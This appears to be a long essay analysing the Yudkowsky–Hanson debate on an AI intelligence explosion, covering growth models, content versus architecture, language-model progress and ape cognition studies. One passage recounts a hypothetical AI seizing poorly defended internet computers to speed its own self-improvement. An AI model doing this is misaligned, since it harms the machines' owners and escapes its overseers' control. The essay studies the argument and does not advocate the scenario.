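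The value of k can change as the system improves. The claim looks convincing if we treat k as constant, because improvement then dies out if k is below 1 and snowballs if k is above 1. But when p is 0.5, ability rises by 1.25 in the first unit of time, 1.75 in the second and 2.25 in the third. Each gain is larger than the last, but the ratio between successive gains falls from 1.4 to 1.29 and keeps getting closer to 1.

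The case of p = 0.5 also illustrates Hanson's point that a real loop need not make growth accelerate. By t = 10, the loop has made ability improve six times as fast as at the start, but growth as a percentage of ability has fallen from 100 percent per unit of time to about 17 percent. Yudkowsky told Hanson that the version with the loop would be slower than the original if returns were less than linear. This isn't true of the square root, because without the loop, y = √t reaches only about 3.2 at t = 10, compared with 36 in the table.

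### The human timescale

Yudkowsky gave Goetz a better answer in 2008, when he said that his analysis amounted to the claim that "the AI will not hit the human timescale keyhole." *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* reprints a summary that also puts it this way and calls progress on a human scale extremely unlikely. On this reading, it matters whether people can keep up with the growth, not whether it is polynomial or exponential.

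The equations above have no units, so t = 10 could mean ten seconds or ten centuries. People would probably see growth as gradual if ability took between a month and twenty years to double. That 240-fold range is a small part of the range that physics allows. Diminishing returns also may not slow a fast start soon enough to help. If p is 0.5 and ability at first doubles in about a day, ability will have grown more than 100,000-fold before doubling takes a year.

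But Goetz pointed out that people will do all the early work, perhaps for many years, and that the AI will still depend on the human economy for a time after that. So its progress begins inside the keyhole, not at a speed picked at random from everything that physics allows. Yudkowsky would need to show that it leaves quickly, and Goetz was asking about this first year or decade.

Yudkowsky described one way this could happen. Suppose an AI is improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then gets ten thousand times as much computing power by renting computers or taking over poorly defended ones on the internet. Even if that makes it only ten times as fast, every later improvement to its code will also run on all the extra hardware and so have a larger effect. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile that is just below the critical point. This is a reason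 to think k could jump, though it depends on the AI finding a large amount of unused computing power at the right moment.

He also thought that no mathematics could predict the course of such a takeoff, because it would have too many sudden jumps and bottlenecks. Goetz replied that without quantitative predictions, nobody could rule out gradual growth or say that the rise might take an hour or a day but not six months. Goetz was willing to accept on informal arguments that a foom was probable, but he wanted to see equations with specific numbers before he would believe it was almost inevitable.

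### Returns on reinvested thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky turned the dispute into an open research problem about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI can use its thinking to get more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms, all of which let it do more thinking, and he asked how large the return would be. He wanted each side to write down a curve for this return and say which curves it thought history had already ruled out. He now described three positions instead of two outcomes, with k below 1, slightly above 1 or far above 1.

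He called the case where k is below 1 an "intelligence fizzle". Returns are then logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in effort adds only a fixed amount. For example, if gains equal the base-10 logarithm of the work put in, an AI that puts in 1,000 units of work gains 3 units. Reinvesting those 3 units raises the gain to 3.0013, and after that it barely changes.

Goetz had made this objection in 2008, arguing that knowledge builds on itself only when it keeps spreading into new fields. People who keep working on one problem, such as curing cancer or making faster chips, need exponentially more resources to keep progress constant. An AI that kept studying how to improve itself would be in the same position.

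One reply is that returns depend on the method. Michael Vassar, another commenter, had observed that human chess players seem to improve steadily with steady study, but programs need exponentially more computing to rise through the same ranks. This did not surprise Yudkowsky, because Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov, searched through possible moves, while Kasparov searched through the patterns he had learned to see in the game. An AI that understood the structure of its own design might similarly avoid logarithmic returns, at least for a while.

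Whether returns look weak or strong also depends on the scale of measurement, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out. Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess strength, are logarithms of a more basic measure based on the odds of winning. So when a program's rating rises in a straight line, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Chess ratings also don't measure how much faster a program's designers could produce the next one.

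Goetz also objected that the whole argument ignored negative feedback. Yudkowsky asked for a plausible example other than diminishing returns. He thought that bureaucracy and bad incentives were mainly what slowed human economic growth, and that an AI would not have them. Goetz answered that societies and AIs both expand until they are as complex as they can manage, and then make mistakes again, however intelligent they have become.

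### How a growing population can keep progress steady

The middle position in Yudkowsky's 2013 report is that each improvement leads to slightly more than one other (k is slightly above 1). He called this "intelligence combustion" and attributed it roughly to Hanson. The argument for it is that the world economy has grown more or less exponentially for decades, as we would expect if k were slightly above 1. On this view, AIs would gradually speed up the economy without any one of them getting far ahead of the rest.

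In 2008 Yudkowsky said that human knowledge produced more knowledge with k above 1. This is awkward for the claim that self-improvement either flatlines or fooms, because such a loop would have been running for centuries without a foom. He could answer that each round of improvement was slow and that human brains stayed the same. But steady growth may not show that k was above 1, because the number of people looking for ideas was also growing.

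The economist Charles Jones showed how this works in a 1995 model, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses as a starting point. Let A be the level of technology and L the number of researchers. Technology then improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

Here δ is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time may duplicate one another's work, so twice as many may get less than twice as much done. The larger β is, the faster ideas become harder to find as technology advances.

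When λ = 1 and β = 2, each doubling of technology takes four times as long as the one before if the number of researchers stays the same. With these values, dividing the equation by A gives a percentage growth rate of δL/A², which stays constant if L grows twice as fast as A. So if the number of researchers grows by 2 percent a year, technology can grow by 1 percent a year indefinitely, even though each discovery makes the next one harder. In general, the steady growth rate of technology is λ/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers.

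In this example, the growth of knowledge would slow on its own, but a growing population keeps it steady. An economist who saw only the steady growth might conclude that knowledge was producing more knowledge with k just above 1. Yudkowsky mentioned that having more people may have contributed to progress. Jones's model shows that population growth could be the reason progress stayed exponential.

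### When the researchers are software

An AI could change this by letting technology produce researchers directly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which AI can do research as well as people can and A stands for how efficiently it uses computing power. If C is the amount of computing power, the amount of AI labour is L = CA. A twofold gain in efficiency means that twice as many AI researchers can run on the same chips. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

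dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

With computing power fixed, this is the equation in the table above, apart from a constant, with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is explosive if λ is greater than β, meaning that the gain from having more researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of the work. If λ is 1, a β of 0.5 gives a p of 1.5, and ability becomes infinite in a finite time. A β of 1.5 gives a p of 0.5, and progress continues without exploding. With the β of 2 from the human example, progress is linear.

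This is much like the loop between population and invention, but the delay is far shorter because a company can immediately copy a more efficient program onto existing chips.

Jones's model also suggests how to estimate the returns. In a field that has been growing steadily, λ/β is the growth rate of the software's efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, the ratio would be 1.5. Because this is above 1, replacing the human researchers with software would lead to explosive growth. If efficiency had doubled only once, the ratio would be 0.5, and growth would be slower than exponential.

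Such estimates tell us little about the long run. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that outcomes are extremely sensitive near the borderline, while measurements of AI progress are rough and noisy. In the table, ability at t = 1 is 2.6 when p is 0.9 and 2.9 when p is 1.1, although only the second ever becomes infinite. A measured ratio above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but the returns could change beyond the range in which they were measured.

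Explosive growth in this model means more and more AI labour of human quality, which also isn't quite an intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats this as something like a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on making themselves smarter.

### Fast loops and slow loops

The differential equations in this debate treat improvement as continuous, but a real AI has to finish one improvement before it can use it to make the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time this takes the "generation time" and argues that forecasters have neglected it. Suppose each round increases ability by the square of its current value. Starting from 1, ability goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth round. In the continuous version of this equation, ability becomes infinite at t = 1. If every round takes a year, ability grows very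 large but is always finite. It can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds get shorter and shorter, as they did for the engineers running on their own chips.

The time each round of improvement takes probably can't fall to zero. Rewriting the instructions and tools around a model may take seconds, training a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips could take decades. Instructions and tools are only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, just as Engelbart's mouse affected only a small part of what makes people good at it. The gains from rewriting them should therefore run out quickly if nothing else improves.

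*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sketches the path that would follow if each round of improvement raised ability by the same proportion and rounds had a minimum length. Ability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. Growth then speeds up as AI takes over the work and the rounds get shorter. Once they can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate, until ability approaches some limit and levels off. This path could be dangerous even though ability never rises to infinity. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress.

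For a foom in weeks, the quick loops would have to be enough by themselves. Yudkowsky made this explicit in 2013, when he described the third position, an "intelligence explosion", as one in which k is far above 1 for prompt improvements. These are improvements that an AI can make and reinvest without waiting for new chip factories, such as rewriting its software or getting access to more computers. His main evidence was that human ancestors had become much more intelligent without needing exponentially more evolution, which suggests that better minds may not be very hard to find. This evidence gives no figure for how much an AI could gain from software alone before it needed new hardware or slow experiments. If those gains fell just short of keeping k above 1, the slower steps would limit the AI's growth, as delayed neutrons limited the growth of the reaction in the Chicago pile.

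## Does a mind gain more from what it knows or from how it is built?

A foom in weeks would require software improvements that are both powerful and quick to make. Hanson doubted that many exist. He thought a mind's power comes mostly from the huge number of things it knows, which no single team could collect quickly. Yudkowsky thought that power comes mostly from how the mind learns, and that a few insights about learning might make an enormous difference.

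Hanson called what a mind knows its content and how it is built its architecture. A system's content is its small, modular features, which can change without disturbing the rest, and its architecture is its most important and least modular features. A mind's content includes facts, routines, strategies and anything else that helps it direct its attention well. Hanson warned that people might think he meant only direct facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

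### Lenat's lesson

Hanson took his view partly from Douglas Lenat, whose program Eurisko had improved itself for a while and then stalled. Lenat concluded that AIs learn slowly because they know so little, and that people should enter knowledge by hand until a system knows enough to ask good questions, read and learn for itself. He set out to do this with Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts written in a logical language. In 1993 Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote that sooner or later "someone has to bite the Content bullet," because researchers could get only so far by adjusting the architecture.

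In a 1 December 2008 post, Hanson called this a reasonable view and said he would expect serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge. He added that if architecture is overrated, a foom that starts from a better architecture is less plausible.

Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no real knowledge. He suggested replacing all the English names in an AI with random labels to see what it could still do. The chess program Deep Blue would play as well as before. Cyc might still be able to count and check some simple logic, but he thought the test would show that it had no knowledge of the real world. Hanson replied that this was a terrible test, because if someone replaced every word you said or heard with a random one, you couldn't hold a conversation, however much you knew.

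At the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky called Cyc, Lenat's knowledge database, "an iota of evidence" against Hanson's view, because Lenat had put in a great deal of knowledge and Cyc had not taken off. Hanson answered that nobody knew how much knowledge was enough. That is a fair defence of a young project, but it weakens each year that the database grows without learning quickly. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of both men's predictions, sides with Yudkowsky on this point. It notes that Cyc's makers claim 25 million axioms, and that the leading AI systems have not needed to import any of them.

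Cyc's failure is strong evidence against entering facts by hand but weaker evidence against the importance of content, since a system could get its content in other ways. Hanson acknowledged in 2011 that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format.

### A city or a car

Hanson compared a mind to New York. Many of the city's roads, subways and pipes are in the wrong place, but he predicted that if somebody built a better-planned city in the desert and invited everyone to move there, few would come. Layout matters, but New York is valuable mainly because millions of people are already there doing particular things. In a 2010 post he had imagined geniuses who discover a deep theory of cities, build the perfect one, earn trillions and enslave the world. He wrote that nobody worries about this, because cities work well by getting lots of details right, and he thought minds were similar.

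Yudkowsky said that intelligence is more like a car, a machine with a definite function. A car moves because a few major parts work together, not because it has a mysterious quality of "forwardness" made up of thousands of little things. He guessed that researchers needed about ten more big insights to understand intelligence, and probably fewer than a hundred.

Hanson replied that "intelligence" is more like "betterness", a name for a vast range of abilities that people value. Teams often get far ahead in one narrow technology, but he thought Yudkowsky was imagining a team that got ahead in everything at once. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was a fairly narrow technology, and that a machine with enough of it would then produce all the other things.

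The two comparisons lead to opposite predictions about a new AI but don't show which is right. Something that learns is a better test. Yudkowsky asked Hanson whether a human baby gets raw data fed into the right architecture, though he admitted that babies are generally a terrible analogy for AI. Hanson agreed that babies have a good architecture and receive raw data, but said they also inherit a lot of information about which patterns to expect, and that adults direct their attention and tell them things. Yudkowsky answered that he pictured an AI in much the same way, but with less built in at the start. Their views were closer here than their comparisons suggest, and they differed mainly over how much a good learner needs to be given.

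### Science as a master trick

Yudkowsky argued that Hanson had to show both that content matters and that there was no "master trick" for learning or producing it. A mind that found such a trick could start out knowing little and still catch up with minds that knew far more.

His historical example was the scientific method. Chemists and biologists developed different skills but used the same basic method. People found one core insight, applied it widely and then built up specialised skills much faster than earlier civilisations had. He thought farming might have followed a similar course, with the general idea of growing plants coming first and the skills for each crop later.

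Hanson replied that most innovation consists of small gains, like the many little steps that made locomotives faster and more efficient. He thought science had depended on large networks of specialists, so he saw it more as something a large society became able to sustain than as a single insight.

Yudkowsky's use of science as an example of a master trick supports the view that science is recursive. If he is right, science was a discovery that made people much better at discovering things in every field, without changing anyone's brain. That is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense. Yudkowsky could reply that an AI might find even better tricks by changing how it learns, and that science shows only that such tricks exist. But he can't use science as his best example of a master trick and also treat everything above the level of the brain as minor.

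The example gives less support to the idea of a local foom. Scientists spread their method by teaching and publishing it, so a master trick can transform the world without leaving one group in charge.

### Two distinctions that look like one

Hanson and Yudkowsky drew different distinctions, though they often seemed to be arguing about the same one. Hanson separated small, modular features from deep structure, while Yudkowsky separated knowledge from the algorithms that acquire and use it, a distinction his five levels divide further. Hanson's answer also depends on which system is meant, because a scientific institution can be part of a society's architecture while each scientist learns it as a set of rules.

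Neither man sorted the four cases below, but their definitions give fairly clear answers.

| Change | Hanson's distinction | Yudkowsky's distinction |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Architecture for a society, which depends on it for almost everything; for a speaker, individual words are content | A particular language is knowledge; the ability to learn one is cognitive |
| Writing | Architecture for a society whose laws, trade and schools rely on it; content for a person who learns to read | Knowledge, or metaknowledge when people use it to work out ideas |
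| Peer review (checking by other experts before publication) | Probably architecture for science, although one journal can change its rules without disturbing the others; content for a scientist | Metaknowledge |
| A larger working memory (how much a person can hold in mind at once) | Architecture for a person, since nearly all thinking uses it; content for a society if only one member has it | Cognitive |

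The two distinctions can classify the same change differently. Suppose an AI speeds up its own learning through a million tiny changes to its code. Yudkowsky would say that it had rewritten its cognitive algorithms. Hanson would call most of the changes content. He said in 2011 that if architecture consists of a million little pieces, it is really content. The AI would be improving itself recursively even in Yudkowsky's narrow sense, but if each change took work to find and could leak to competitors, its progress might look much as Hanson expected.

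The scientific method is the opposite case. Yudkowsky would put it above the cognitive level because it is a kind of knowledge, but it is also a single deep change to how a society learns. The chance of a foom therefore depends more directly on Hanson's distinction. One AI is more likely to get far ahead of the others if a few changes bring most of the gains, whether or not those changes are to its algorithms.

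### What AlphaGo Zero showed

In October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught Go program that Yudkowsky cited against Chollet. Earlier versions used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and were first trained on games between human experts. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and no human games.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, called AlphaGo Zero's success some evidence for his side. People had built up Go tactics over centuries and taught them to children. DeepMind discarded this knowledge, and the program got better. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson, such stores of knowledge were supposed to prevent rapid gains. Hanson also expected an AI to need components from many companies, but one laboratory had built this fairly simple system. In about two years, computer Go had gone from nowhere near beating a professional to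 far beyond any human. This happened without a program redesigning itself, and Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against such speed.

Hanson replied that programmers have long had simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool and expected others to follow. But he argued that people solve most practical problems by combining simple tools in very complicated ways, and that managing the complexity is usually the hard part. He doubted that a few tools would ever be enough to do most of the work in the world economy. He had made a similar point after earlier progress in Go, writing in *How Different AGI Software* that big leaps in innovation are rare and most of the value comes from many small innovations.

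Several commenters thought Hanson was dismissing the evidence too quickly, because DeepMind had started with the complicated combination and improved the program by removing parts of it. I think they were right that this counts slightly in Yudkowsky's favour. But Go is unusually well suited to self-teaching, since a program can produce as much accurate experience as it needs. AlphaGo Zero shows that a learner doesn't need human content when it can make better content itself. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection, and said Hanson's side would now have to claim that the real world contains many facts that even a very fast learner couldn't pick up quickly.

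One commenter who leaned towards Hanson's view said they would change their mind if evidence over a long period showed AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complicated; AlphaGo Zero was only one data point.

### A simple learner that reads everything

Language models have since supplied much more evidence. A language model is a neural network that learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast collection of text. The same training procedure works for chemistry and law, so developers don't write a separate module for each. The model learns whatever helps it predict the text.

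This seems to favour architecture. In December 2008, Hanson wrote that it was "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Yudkowsky later said that events had gone further in his direction than he had expected. He was surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needed before it began to generalise.

But the text is the written record of human culture. In a comment under the same post, Hanson told Yudkowsky that AI builders would have to "find a way to inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". That is a good description of training a language model. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that we should think of large models less as intelligent agents than as a technology that, like writing, lets people use information others have accumulated.

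So Hanson was right that most of an AI's knowledge would come from people, and Yudkowsky was closer to right about how the AI would acquire it. Yudkowsky had never expected an AI to rediscover everything alone. At the 2011 debate he said that it could "cheat" by downloading what it needed from the internet. He thought a good learner could absorb human content quickly, while Hanson thought this would be a much greater obstacle.

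Language models also provide new evidence in the argument over random labels. Software assigns a number to each piece of text that a model learns from. If developers shuffled these numbers before training, the model would learn just as much. Knowledge can therefore come from relations between arbitrary labels, given enough text and a good way of learning from it. A trained model would fail if someone then shuffled its labels, but as Hanson had pointed out, a person whose labels were shuffled would fail too.

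### Dividing up the gains

Researchers have tried to measure where the progress in language models came from, usually by asking how much less computing power a newer method needs to reach the same performance. By an earlier estimate, better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the innovations behind this figure. They replaced the newer components of a small modern model with older ones. Most components made less than a twofold difference, and all of them together made less than a tenfold one. They then compared two whole designs. The older one, the LSTM, reads text in order and carries forward a summary of what it has read. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, can relate each word directly to the earlier words in a passage.

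The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extended to the scale of notable models in 2023, the trend implies a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more text added another 3.7-fold gain, and smaller changes brought the total to about 3,360-fold. These gains multiply, so they are easiest to compare in doublings. The Transformer accounts for 8.5 of the roughly 11.7 doublings and the better rule for 1.9, which together make up 88 percent of the total.

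This supports Yudkowsky's view that a few insights can outweigh many small improvements. But those insights might not help a machine in a basement much, because Gundlach and colleagues estimate that with little computing power, all the progress in methods may have produced a gain of only about 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware. They also point out that a breakthrough may look unimportant in small experiments. An AI that tested ideas on a small computer might therefore overlook its best one. The 352-fold figure is uncertain, because their largest models had fewer than 30 million adjustable numbers and they had to extrapolate a long way.

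They also ran no experiments on data, but Patel and Han (2026) did in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. The paper compared advances in model design from GPT-2 (2019) to the newer OLMo-2 with advances in training text over a similar period. The older text, about 9 billion word-pieces, came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Newer collections draw on the whole internet, and their makers use programs that predict which pages will most improve a model. Patel and Han found that most of the gain came from better data, but they called it naive to conclude that the work on models had mattered much less.

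The two results conflict less than they seem to. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so Patel and Han's comparison starts after the largest change that Gundlach and colleagues found. Each study leaves out the other's main source of progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers both explanations possible and warns that changing some assumptions could shift the estimates by almost a factor of ten.

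In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for whatever remains after forecasters subtract the growth in computing power. "Data progress" is also misleading if we read it as a growing stock of knowledge. A program that picks out the most useful pages adds no knowledge to the world, but it is a better way of choosing what to study, which is metaknowledge in Yudkowsky's scheme. Hanson could still count it as content if it consists of many small improvements to the selection.

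Such studies can also only partly answer the original question. They measure progress between two dates, and every model they compare had access to human writing, so they don't measure how much a model would know without it. A Transformer trained on no text would know nothing about the world, and an LSTM trained on the same text as a Transformer, with the same computing power, is much less capable. Because content and architecture each make the other more valuable, a model's ability can't be divided into a percentage from each.

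### Would content hold back a foom?

Computing power is separate from both what a mind knows and how it is built, and it turned out to matter more than Yudkowsky expected. In 2008 he guessed that a mind about as smart as a human could run on an ordinary desktop computer. In 2011 Hanson predicted that future superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources." *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges Hanson closer to the truth here, because AI developers made much of their progress after 2012 by using far more computing power. A project that needs a huge data centre is harder to hide and depends more on suppliers.

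Hanson also expected content to spread. Yudkowsky argued that if two AIs each formed their own concept of an apple, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language", so improvements would tend to stay where they began. Hanson replied that new technologies begin in many styles, then settle on common standards, which make sharing easier. Most developers did settle on the Transformer, and according to the 2023 review, they can adapt one model to many tasks, or even combine two related models by averaging their internal numbers. Commenters objected that averaging works only when the models share much of their early training, and that developers mostly train new models from scratch. But one model can also learn from another's written answers, as people do. Knowledge therefore spreads between separately built models more easily than Yudkowsky's argument implies, though a company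 can still keep its best model's answers private.

The same review lists the importance of human content among the questions that are hard to score. One commenter would have scored it in Hanson's favour, since the most useful models in 2023 relied so heavily on imitating human experts. Developers have since made more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from the results. This is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned, but the model starts with what it has absorbed from human writing, including the methods of science and whatever master tricks people have written down.

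People have never written down much of what they know about doing their jobs. An AI might therefore need millions of recorded examples of each job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers this and similar objections and concludes that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but wouldn't stop it from accelerating. Even a long delay would help Hanson's case only if it gave other developers time to catch up. If one company could collect the missing examples and keep them private, its lead would come partly from what its AI had learned.

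## How much of human intelligence comes from the brain, and how much from culture?

Hanson and Yudkowsky both drew on the divergence of humans from chimpanzees, the only case they knew of in which a change in minds had led to an enormous gain in power. The two species had a common ancestor only several million years ago and, by the figure Yudkowsky used, share 95 percent of their DNA. Yet humans build nuclear power stations, while chimpanzees use branches to fish for ants. Yudkowsky took this as a sign of how much a modest improvement in brain design can do. Hanson thought it mainly showed how much a species gains when it can pass on what it learns.

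### What each side made of the chimpanzee

At the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky said that brain scans show almost exactly the same areas in humans and chimpanzees, with some of them larger in humans. He thought five million years was too short for evolution to add much complex new machinery. The human brain is about three times as large as we would expect in a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. Yet there is no branch of science in which chimpanzees outperform people by knowing more. Yudkowsky compared this to dialing a phone number, where getting 90 percent of the digits right doesn't partly connect you to the person.

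In 2008 he had suggested that general intelligence might have a threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful once someone fits the last gear, but he said there was little evidence for this. Instead, many changes might have followed one another, with better models of other people leading to better models of oneself, then to language, politics and competition to be witty. Or early humans might have become more curious and used similar brainpower for different things.

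Hanson wrote that the ancestors of humans stumbled on some key innovations in the brain but couldn't pass them to chimpanzees, because useful genes rarely cross from one species to another. These innovations could spread only as humans spread. Later innovations, such as farming, could also spread by imitation and conversation, so whoever had them first gained less of a lead. In Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate, Hanson says we already understand the key difference between humans and chimpanzees, which is that humans can save knowledge that used to be lost when its owner died.

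Yudkowsky had said much the same in June 2008. He wrote that a cat's brain learns, but what it learns is lost when the cat dies, so cats have little cumulative effect on the world. Human skills accumulate because people pass them on through language and writing. So both men thought that a change in the brain had made culture possible, and that much of human ability then came from culture.

Hanson accepted that a change in architecture might have let humans share culture, and that it was powerful. He asked how many more changes like that remained to be found, since he thought a machine in a basement would need a series of them to overtake the world. Yudkowsky thought it might need only one or two. Hanson then asked whether Yudkowsky meant some kind of "metaculture" that machines would accumulate and people don't. Yudkowsky answered that human brains had cut the time needed to produce new content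 from millions of years to hours, and that faster hardware might do something similar again.

Hanson also suggested that chimpanzees might be held back less by limited intelligence than by unwillingness to take orders. People use only a few animal species, and they chose them because they were easy to manage, not because they were clever. Yudkowsky asked whether domesticated chimpanzees would make good scientists. Hanson replied that they could do many jobs in human society, even in laboratories. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why no chimpanzee has made a scientific discovery.

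Yudkowsky's example was Kanzi, whom he called a chimpanzee but who was a bonobo, a closely related species. As an infant, Kanzi learned to communicate with symbols by watching researchers try to teach his adoptive mother. In later tests he responded correctly to about 72 percent of 660 unfamiliar spoken requests, slightly more than a two-year-old girl did. Human company had clearly made a large difference to him, but he never progressed much beyond that level, while the girl was still in the early stages of learning language.

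### Toddlers and apes take the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues compared two explanations for the human advantage over other apes. If a larger brain makes people better at every kind of thinking, young children should beat apes by about the same margin on all kinds of task. If people mainly have special skills for learning from one another, children should be ahead on social tasks but not on physical ones.

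Researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but had not started school. In the physical tasks, participants had to keep track of a hidden reward as it moved, compare quantities, or use a stick to pull in something out of reach. In the social tasks, they had to follow someone's gaze, interpret a gesture, or solve a problem after watching someone else solve it.

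| Average share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
| Social tasks | about 74% | about 33–36% | about 33–36% |

The chimpanzees beat the children at using the stick and at combining quantities. The children were better at working out causes before they acted, and they did better in all three social areas tested.

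This counts against the idea that a brain three times as large simply does everything better, but brains could still be important, because Herrmann and colleagues argue that humans evolved their social skills. They think these skills appear early and let a child learn everything else, and that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities. On this view, the most important brain difference was in the ability to learn from others, which fits both Hanson's account and Yudkowsky's.

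Equal scores when the children were two and a half don't show that an adult human without culture would reason about the physical world like a chimpanzee. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's brains still had years of growth ahead. The choice of experimenter may also have affected the scores, because a human gave all the tests, so the children were dealing with their own species and the apes were not.

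Other animals also did surprisingly well. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that 18 macaques and baboons performed largely comparably to apes on the same tests. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reached a similar conclusion about ravens, whose brains are a small fraction of the size of apes' brains. Either a larger brain adds little to these abilities, or the tasks are too simple to detect what it adds. If the tasks are too simple, the tie between toddlers and chimpanzees on physical tasks is weaker evidence than it looks.

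Social learning may also make animals better at solving problems alone. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) compared two kinds of orangutan living in similar conditions in zoos. Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than Bornean ones and explored more cautiously and less roughly. We would expect this if animals with more chances to learn from others evolved brains that were better at learning in general. If so, brains and culture were never separate causes, because each affected how the other developed.

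### A box with three prizes

Hanson thought the key difference was the ability to build on what others had learned, which the battery barely tested. In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), Dean, Kendal and colleagues designed a puzzle box to test it. Sliding a door released a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further and released a better one, and turning a dial released the best. The apes and monkeys got carrot, apple and then grapes, while the children got increasingly attractive stickers.

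They gave the box to groups, so that anyone could watch and copy a successful member. Four groups of chimpanzees had it for 30 hours each. Only one of the 33 animals reached the third stage, and four others reached the second. A group of capuchin monkeys had the box for 53 hours, and only two got as far as the second stage. But 15 of the 35 children, who were three or four years old, reached the third stage within two and a half hours.

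The children worked on the box together. They gave one another 23 clear pieces of instruction, such as telling a friend which button to push, and handed over 215 of the stickers they had won. They also copied one another's moves more often than not. The animals never taught in this way and never gave away a reward. All the children who reached the third stage had received help or had mostly copied, and children who received more teaching tended to get further. Dean and colleagues found no good evidence that the animals failed because others stole their rewards, because dominant animals monopolised the box, or because they were satisfied with carrot.

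The box may also have been hard for chimpanzees but fairly easy for children, with or without help. Eleven children in the experiment had received no help and none reached the third stage, but they may have been less interested in the box to begin with. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, therefore gave the same box to 35 children, one at a time for 20 minutes each, and some reached the final stage alone.

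So the children did not need help, and part of their advantage may come from what each child can work out alone. Reindl and colleagues point out that the conclusion also depends on the definition of cumulative culture. Some researchers use the term for any skill that improves as individuals learn from one another and add to it. Others reserve it for skills that nobody could have invented alone, such as making a bow and arrow. Solving the puzzle box meets only the first definition.

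More recent work on apes has used the stricter standard. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024), Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave two groups of chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia, 66 in all, a machine that dispensed peanuts. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to find a wooden ball, hold a drawer open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. None did this in the first three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the skill over the next three months. So chimpanzees can learn from others a skill they don't seem to invent for themselves.

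Wild chimpanzees may accumulate skills too. Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues, also in 2024, used genetic evidence of past migration to compare chimpanzee populations across Africa. They found that populations linked by past migration were more likely to share the most complex habits, which require using several tools in order. This suggests that migrating females carried skills from group to group and that later chimpanzees added to them, though the genetic evidence can't show this directly.

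The primatologist Victoria Horner cautioned in Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't* that chimpanzees can imitate and cooperate, and that Dean's data didn't show that they completely lack cumulative culture. If she is right, humans became much better at something apes could already do, perhaps good enough that skills began to build up faster than they were lost. That would be a threshold like the one Yudkowsky suspected, but it would depend on how well a population keeps its knowledge as well as how well any one brain thinks.

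### Can culture build the tools of thought?

In the arguments so far, the brain provides the ability to learn and culture provides what people learn. The Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes disputes this division in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018). She compares what people learn to grain and the mental mechanisms they learn with to mills. Most psychologists think that culture supplies the grain and genes supply the mills. Heyes argues that culture also builds some of the mills, including imitation, language and the ability to work out what other people are thinking.

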